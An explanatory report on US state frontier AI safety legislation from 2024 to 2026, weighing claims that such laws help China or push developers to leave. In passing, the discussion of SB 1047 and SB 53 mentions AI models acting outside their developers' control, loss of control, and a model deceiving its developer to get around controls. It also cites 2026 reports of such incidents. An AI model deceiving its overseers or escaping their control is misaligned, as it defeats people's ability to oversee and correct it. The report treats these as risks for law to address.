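# The claim that state AI safety laws help China and drive developers away: US frontier AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

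## What the argument says and what it would need to be true

State frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Opponents have given much the same warning about each measure, that state regulation slows American developers, gives China the lead and pushes companies to leave.

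An early version of the argument appeared while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and a range of industry associations predicted the bill would hamper innovation and make both California and the US less competitive. The prediction covers US competition with foreign developers, above all Chinese ones, and California's competition with Texas, Florida and anywhere else a company might go. The view that a state should hold back from regulating because foreign developers would gain can be called the foreign-rival argument. OpenAI made its own case in letters to California officials in 2024 and 2025.

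The argument recurs partly because states keep passing AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 that 29 states had enacted that year by July 1. Few of them concern frontier models, but the bills that do tend to borrow definitions from one another, so each new one applies to the same handful of companies. Federal politics is another reason. The Trump administration has treated AI policy as a race to win, particularly against China, and state regulation as an obstacle, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Opponents can also use the argument against almost any bill without studying its text closely, because every legal duty imposes some burden and there is always a Chinese competitor.

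### What the laws regulate

Under these laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes a huge body of data. A FLOP is one step of the arithmetic these adjustments require. The total number of FLOPs measures the scale of the training, but not how capable or dangerous the resulting model is.

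The compute threshold of 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion operations. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the vetoed California bill, defines a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. A real training run on it would take longer because it would not use the full capacity.

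Under the three enacted laws, a developer's duties also depend on its size. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has fewer duties, mainly to provide a basic transparency report and give notice of serious incidents.

The laws' main requirement is that large developers write and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the archive's copy of the California law, lists ten subjects that the framework must address. The developer must explain how it decides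 that a model is capable enough to be dangerous (for instance, able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon), what precautions follow, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds when something goes wrong.

SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so each company chooses their content. But a developer violates the law if it doesn't follow the framework it publishes.

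SB 1047 required considerably more. Before training began, a developer had to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. This difference matters a great deal for the argument about China, because a rule that can stop a release might delay a developer by months, while writing a required document mostly takes staff time.

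### How a bill becomes law, and how federal law can displace it

In each of these states, a bill must pass two legislative chambers and then go to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto only with a supermajority. Governors can also negotiate changes, as Kathy Hochul did with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which she signed separately on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A warning that companies will leave probably carries the most weight with the governor, who answers for the whole state's economy.

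Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a national rule that overrides conflicting state rules, or bar the states from regulating a subject at all. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. SB 1047 and SB 53 both contain a clause that makes them yield wherever federal law preempts them.

| Measure | Year | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
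|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute; also some costly fine-tuned models | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, 72-hour incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%; damages on top | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, 15-day incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Signed September 2025; operative January 1, 2026 |
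| New York RAISE Act | 2025, amended 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection, disclosure statement, yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

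The penalties give a rough idea of scale. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue line. SB 1047 would have exposed the developer of a newly trained model just over the cost line to penalties of about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### Five claims inside one argument

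Opponents usually present the case against these laws as a single warning. It contains at least five separate claims, each with its own conditions.

The overtaking claim is that a law would slow US developers enough for Chinese developers to catch up or pass them. The law would have to delay the work that sets the pace of progress, such as training runs and major releases, and the total delay would have to match or exceed the American lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months, that US developers release two models a year, and that a law delays work on each by one week. A Chinese rival keeping its own pace would need thirteen years to catch up. With a three-month delay per model, it would need one year. Both figures assume that the delays add up. If a developer can train its next model while it finishes the paperwork for the last one, each release is late by the same amount,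 so the gap shrinks once and then stays the same.

The argument depends on how much delay a state law adds beyond the safety work developers already do. The California legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS finds that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any current US state law. A company that already does most of this work, voluntarily or to comply with EU rules, loses little time when California requires it too. The delay also depends on when a requirement must be met, and SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report when it releases the model.

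The unbound-rival claim is that Chinese developers would ignore the law, so it would burden only their US competitors. None of the three enacted laws exempts foreign companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, regardless of who trained them. The claim therefore holds only if Chinese developers fall outside the law in some other way. Their models or revenues might be below the thresholds, or New York's attorney general might have no practical way to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

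Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make this more plausible. A business in Albany could run a Chinese model on its own servers, and the RAISE Act would put no duty on that business, because the duties fall on the developer. Even then, a rival that escapes the law gains very little unless compliance costs US companies a significant amount.

The relocation claim predicts that developers, founders or engineers would leave the regulating state. For that to happen, the law must apply based on a developer's location, and complying must cost more than moving. Many state laws instead apply to any company that offers a product in the state, wherever its offices are. New York's law uses both tests, so a developer that trained models in New York and sold them only elsewhere could escape by leaving, but one that moved to Austin and kept its New York customers would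 still be covered. SB 53 has no territorial clause, which could leave it more exposed to constitutional challenge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Founders and engineers are a somewhat different case. A new company with no frontier model has no duties under any of these laws, so its founders would have to leave because of duties they might face years later, or because they take the law as a sign that stricter ones will follow. The destination also matters, since moving from California to Illinois would not help them avoid such duties.

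The withdrawal claim is that a developer might instead stay where it is and stop offering its models in the regulating state. This makes sense only if complying costs more than the state's customers are worth and the company can keep its product out of the state. Withdrawing must also end the company's duty to comply, which it would not do under the RAISE Act for a company that still develops models in New York. Withdrawal becomes less worthwhile with each state that copies the law. A company that has already written a safety framework for California would save only the extra cost of New York's own requirements by leaving the New York market, but would lose all its revenue there.

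The last claim, the patchwork claim, is that differing state laws together cost more than one federal rule would. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard, since developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. Both descriptions fit the texts, because the definitions match almost word for word, but California allows 15 days to report most incidents where New York allows 72 hours, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

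The argument depends mainly on whether the states' duties overlap or add to one another. A company can meet California's deadline by meeting New York's, so complying with both costs little more than complying with the stricter one, although separate filings and fees add up. The claim would be far stronger if one state required what another forbade. For the claim to hold, a federal rule would also have to replace the state laws. Removing them without a replacement would be a different proposal, because the saving would come from having no rule at all.

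### Where the claims pull apart

Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others. If a law applies to every company that sells in the state, a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters, but complying could still slow the developer down and help Chinese competitors overtake it.

Some of the claims weaken each other. A law that bound only companies located in California would leave Chinese developers free of it and give US developers a reason to leave, which would seem to support both the unbound-rival and relocation claims. But a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would also be free of the law. California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the United States would lose little beyond the disruption of the move. An opponent who argues that the same law would both drive developers to other states and let China overtake them has to explain which developers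 would stay and be slowed, or why moving would delay them so much.

The patchwork claim also fits poorly with the overtaking claim because a federal law that copied SB 53 would resolve the complaint about differing state rules but slow US developers about as much as SB 53 does. A company that asks for one national standard accepts that some rule is tolerable and objects to who writes it and how many versions exist. OpenAI took part of that position in 2024 when, as Kohler notes, it argued that the federal government should handle the national security issues SB 1047 addressed.

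Claims about relocation and withdrawal can be checked, because either would leave visible evidence, such as a headquarters in another state or a model that Californians cannot buy. The claim that China will overtake the United States is harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast American developers would have moved without the law. The closest substitute is to compare the delay that the law's duties plausibly cause with the size of the American lead.

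## California's SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly approved an amended version 48 to 16 in late August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day, 30 to 9, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Because the bill never took effect, its opponents' forecasts were never tested, and the remaining evidence is the bill's text and the reasons people gave for and against it.

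### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties on anyone who trained a "covered model". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power alone cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, could also bring a company under the bill, but only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and changed only with inflation.

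Under SB 1047, developers would have had to do much of the compliance work before training a model. The bill required a way to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, though not copies that other people had downloaded. It also required a written safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Developers also had to guard the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with great skill and resources, such as foreign intelligence services. A stolen model would give a foreign competitor a shortcut, so this duty, if it worked, would have helped to protect an American lead.

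Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use.

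SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

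SB 1047 would not have required developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model. The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing. The heaviest penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction earlier. An injunction could have held up a release for as long as it lasted. Together with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, this is the most plausible way SB 1047 could have delayed a developer by months.

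The standard of liability was less novel. The bill required "reasonable care" and listed what a court should consider, including how closely the developer had followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, noted that developers already owe reasonable care under the common law of torts, which decides when one party must pay for harm to another. They thought the bill mainly clarified how to meet this existing duty, though it also let the state act against a company that refused to test its models.

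### What the August amendments removed

The bill had been harsher at the start of August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main amendments. Legislators removed the criminal penalties for perjury, which had alarmed startup founders, and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, moving some of its functions to an existing agency. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take reasonable care. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would also publish documents they would previously have sent to the Division.

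Several of the best-known objections were made before these changes, to a version of the bill that the governor never received. Opposition continued after the amendments. California members of Congress restated their opposition in an August 19 letter to the Assembly speaker, which House Science Committee Democrats published, and OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce sent letters later that week.

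### What opponents said about China

OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its August 21 letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that a clear federal framework "would help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". He was describing the benefit of federal rules and made no prediction there about how SB 1047 would affect Chinese developers. He came closer to claiming that China would overtake the United States when he wrote that the bill would slow innovation and that OpenAI was concerned about California's ability to help the country keep its technological lead. He didn't say which requirement would cause the slowdown or estimate how long it might last.

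A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the foreign-rival argument more directly. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a handout for legislators before the vote, the coalition warned that the bill would weaken California's advantage and open the door for other countries to dominate AI, and that those countries might not follow the rules the bill would impose on developers in California. This warning combined the overtaking claim with the unbound-rival claim, although the coalition never named China. The coalition also assumed that the rules would bind only developers in California, but the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, regardless of where the company was.

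Other opponents spoke of American leadership in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would weaken the US position as the global leader in technology. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned that it could "undermine America's global leadership in AI", and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the same words. The shared wording suggests coordination, so the two letters shouldn't count as independent assessments.

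The most developed version of the argument concerned open-weight models. In an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that smaller companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies had made them available. She argued that if the original developer became liable for what others did with a model, it would stop releasing models openly, and US competitiveness would suffer. Lofgren didn't mention China. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

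Unlike the others, this version of the claim includes a mechanism. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and the final bill required it to consider beforehand what could happen if others modified the model, including by removing its safeguards. A cautious company might well have kept a large model closed. Startups that wanted a free model to build on would then have looked elsewhere, and Chinese developers were offering good ones.

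The final text did not impose some of the burdens that critics feared, though. Lofgren worried that developers would have to be able to switch off models on which other businesses depended, but the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. The bill also covered harms only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled them. Stoica's own evidence makes the bill's likely effect harder to isolate. Three of the six best open models at the time already came from China, by a ranking method he had helped devise, even though no American law had held back their competitors.

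Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also focused on open models. She argued that the bill's penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation in California and across the country, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that sensible proposals for AI regulation existed but that SB 1047 was not one of them. He gave a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography as an example of a rule he would welcome. Goldman reported that opponents as a group said the bill could let China take the lead, but the remarks she quoted from Ng were about regulating harmful uses of AI and did not mention China.

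### Predictions that companies and people would leave

OpenAI's Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would drive the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to look for better prospects elsewhere. The bill put no new duties on individual engineers, and it gave those at covered developers new protection if they reported dangers to the state. The prediction therefore assumes that the bill would slow the growth of California's AI companies and that better jobs would then appear outside the state, but OpenAI gave no evidence for either assumption.

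Companies also warned against the bill in letters to legislators. Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI, and the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that its vague language could "kill California tech", as The Markup reported. Academic researchers, most of them at University of California campuses, predicted in a signed statement that the bill would weaken the state's position as a global AI hub, according to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024).

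Lofgren's letter was more specific. She saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", and OpenAI quoted the passage two weeks later. It combines the relocation claim and the withdrawal claim. The relocation claim is weak as she put it, because a company can incorporate in Delaware and keep all its staff in San Francisco, and nothing in SB 1047 depended on where a developer was incorporated.

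Lofgren's example of withdrawal, and the only actual corporate decision she cited, was Meta's recent choice not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in Europe because of European rules. The case shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a big market over regulation. But a developer would have gained much less by withdrawing from California under SB 1047. The bill's duties started before training, so a developer within the state's legal reach couldn't have avoided them by keeping the finished model from Californians. Meta also has its headquarters in California, which makes the state harder for it to avoid than the European Union.

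Wiener called the prediction that developers would leave California a "tired argument". He replied that the bill would apply to any business offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). The final text contains no clause about doing business in California, but it supports him indirectly because its definition of a developer has no geographical limit. How far a California court could have enforced the bill against a company with few ties to the state would have been a constitutional question.

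He also said that technology companies had opposed California's 2018 privacy law and "told us that everyone was going to leave", but that didn't happen. This is a fair reason to discount the same warning about SB 1047, though SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing its main product, which a privacy law doesn't threaten to do.

### The Encina study

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page slide deck dated August 12, appeared to support the relocation claim with economic research. The consultants concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. CalChamber publicized the finding under a headline that called the deck a study.

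The slides name no client, but they are on a CalChamber website. So is a similar deck on a later bill about automated decisions at work, Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), which suggests a standing arrangement between the consultants and the Chamber. In the later deck, Encina estimated that the bill would cost employers at least $523.7 million a year, whereas it did not estimate a compliance cost for SB 1047.

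The consultants also did not survey companies, build an economic model or examine what had happened after earlier California laws. They wrote that the industry was too young to quantify the potential loss easily. Most of the deck describes the size of California's AI industry. The state was home to 32 of the 50 most promising privately held AI companies, by a Forbes ranking, and Bay Area startups had received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world's investment in AI startups. These figures show how much the state would lose if companies left en masse, but not how likely that was.

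The link between the bill and the departures is legal uncertainty. For startups, the consultants based their account of that uncertainty on a question-and-answer page by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's leading opponents. On that page, the firm asked whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data or the cost of a base model. The final text resolved most of these questions by counting only computing power, at market prices, and by counting fine-tuning separately from the original training. The firm also argued that more startups would pass the compute threshold as computing power grew. But the bill covered only models that passed both the compute and cost thresholds, so a startup that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $20 million would have had no obligations under it.

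Encina Advisors had a better point about established companies. Researchers had found a way to get past the safeguards of many leading models, so a developer might be unable to affirm that no unreasonable risk existed. This was a serious problem under the bill's earlier requirement of reasonable assurance. The later standard of reasonable care eased it, since a developer can act carefully and still fail, but a company would not have known exactly what the standard required until a court decided.

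The tax figures are unreliable. The consultants attributed about $1.86 billion in state income tax to a sector with 111,259 employees, but that sector is the government's category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which covers far more than AI. They also reported that capital gains tax receipts had grown from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and called this "a 32% increase", an error that CalChamber repeated. The actual increase is about 132%.

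The consultants expected companies to move to other US states, which already had clusters of AI firms and would cost less to reach than a foreign country. If they were right, the companies would keep competing with Chinese developers from their new locations. The main economic document against SB 1047 therefore does not support the claim that the bill would help China overtake the United States.

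### The call for federal rules

The largest part of OpenAI's letter was about federal regulation, not China or developers leaving. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. He argued that states that built their own oversight would compete for the same few specialists. He called for federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws", but accepted that states could act on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

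This is a reasonable argument about who is competent to regulate, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about foreign rivals. Its weakness in August 2024 was that no comparable federal law existed. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would back the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing and the third would train workers. He didn't describe any of them as imposing a safety duty on developers. OpenAI later changed its position on state laws.

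The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby separate from CalChamber, made a similar argument in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It told the governor that the bill was premature, would duplicate federal work and could create a patchwork of rules that hindered open-source AI. It made no claim about China or about companies leaving.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", a phrase CalChamber used in its case for a national approach. But her own statement called for legislation that would be "a model for the nation and the world", which could include a different Californian bill. She wanted it to help small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", dominate the field.

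### The case from supporters

Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, wrote to Newsom on the day OpenAI sent its letter and gave nearly the opposite assessment. It judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024), though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was not certain of this. Anthropic had previously offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, and it described the August version as halfway between the original and what it had asked for.

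Amodei expected companies like his to be able to handle the burden. He wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all adopted policies similar to the required protocols, and that the main benefit would be requiring companies to have such a policy and be honest about it. If he was right, the extra delay for the leading developers would have been small. His concerns are more informative than the endorsement because they come from a company that expected to comply. They included the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, the unclear division of authority between state officials and auditors, and short deadlines for reporting incidents. He thought these problems were manageable if the state showed restraint.

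Anthropic had its own interest in the bill, because it already had a policy of the kind required and would have spent less on complying than a competitor without one. Even so, its letter is direct evidence from a company the bill would have covered, and Amodei raised no concern about Chinese competitors or about leaving California. He also answered OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that federal regulation might be best in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, given that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

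Wiener's press release answering OpenAI, copied on Longterm Wiki, also listed two former defense officials among the bill's supporters. They were Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Their support suggests that people could worry about national security and still back the bill, but it doesn't show how much time American developers would have lost.

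Four academics, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing system (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had also used the phrase "bare minimum" in their analysis of an earlier version.

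### What Newsom gave as his reasons

The veto message does not mention China, foreign competition or companies leaving the state. Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same count that the consultants at Encina had taken from the Forbes ranking to show how much the state could lose. Newsom instead followed it by writing that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry". The count is also a poor guide to which companies would have had duties under the bill, since few of the companies on a list of promising private firms were training models at a cost of more than $100 million.

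Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

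The bill's text supports part of Newsom's argument. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the agency could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. But Newsom gave no example of such a model and wrote only that they "may emerge". His point about use is less persuasive for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a general-purpose model that can help someone design a weapon can do so whether its developer sells it as a research tool or a travel chatbot.

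The CalChamber industry coalition had raised the threshold objection before Newsom did, complaining in its *Floor Alert* that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and left cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. The coalition saw this as one more reason to have no state bill, but Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. His reasoning also points toward a wider law, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a rule based on actual risk would have to cover some of the startups and university laboratories that most opponents wanted to protect.

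Newsom said he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, Lofgren praised the veto but repeated her view, which Newsom had just rejected, that the federal government should handle the issue. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener objected that Newsom had contradicted himself by faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

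Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond the official ones in his veto message. He had talked about competitiveness in public. At a symposium in May, he said he wanted California to remain a leader in AI, and warned that if the state overregulated and chased "a shiny object", it could end up in "a perilous position". He added that it had an obligation to lead, according to The Markup. In September, he said at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He also said in an interview that it was the kind of decision that depended on how persuasive the last caller had been, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

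These remarks make it likely that concern for California's industry influenced Newsom. He hinted at the same concern in his veto message, where he warned about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But that concern is about California's economy, and none of these statements mentions China, so the veto is poor evidence that the argument about foreign rivals persuaded him.

Newsom's veto message did not criticize the shutdown requirement. In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control, he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that included a "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the narrower law he had signed after the veto did not cover the first of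 those incidents.

### The working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state design workable rules. They worked as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Senator Scott Wiener's office later described their task as developing an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders.

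The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It treated thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It advised legislators to decide what a rule was meant to achieve, choose a threshold to suit that purpose, and keep a way to change both the number and the measure as the technology developed. It considered training compute a useful measure, but thought it worked better for most purposes when combined with others. This was milder than the governor's criticism, and it left Wiener free to use a compute threshold again in his next bill.

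## California's SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the working group had published its final report. At that stage it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener added safety duties for developers, drawing on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly passed the longer bill on September 12, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 had passed the same final step 30 to 9, so the milder bill gained no votes in the Senate. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 on September 29.

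### What changed from the vetoed bill

SB 53 mostly regulates what developers disclose about how they keep their models safe, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated the safety measures themselves. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not require a shutdown capability or a protocol written before training, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. It lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty but does not authorize an injunction against a release, which would have been the most likely cause of a long delay under SB 1047. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office while the bill awaited signature, pointed out that SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm a model causes.

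An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits and set a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), a July 16 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's second analysis, dated September 11, lists what legislators had since cut or softened to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | After the July committee amendments | As enacted |
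|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to who the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of in-house use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
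| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 does little about Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models. It drops the $100 million cost test, so every developer above 10^26 operations has some duties, but the important ones apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company with a dangerous specialized model would still be exempt from them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By then Newsom had the working group's qualified support for thresholds, which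 may have changed his mind. But the bill he signed differs most from the one he vetoed in how heavy its duties are.

### The duties in order

The law applies to a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. From then on, the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer must also tell employees who handle such risks about their right to report them.

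A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a commitment it finds too burdensome, as long as it does so openly.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

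A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer has to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Both can put this information in the system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed and why.

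After release, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

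Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" get the law's special protection. Other employees keep the general protection that California already gave people who report illegal conduct. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility for the special protection.

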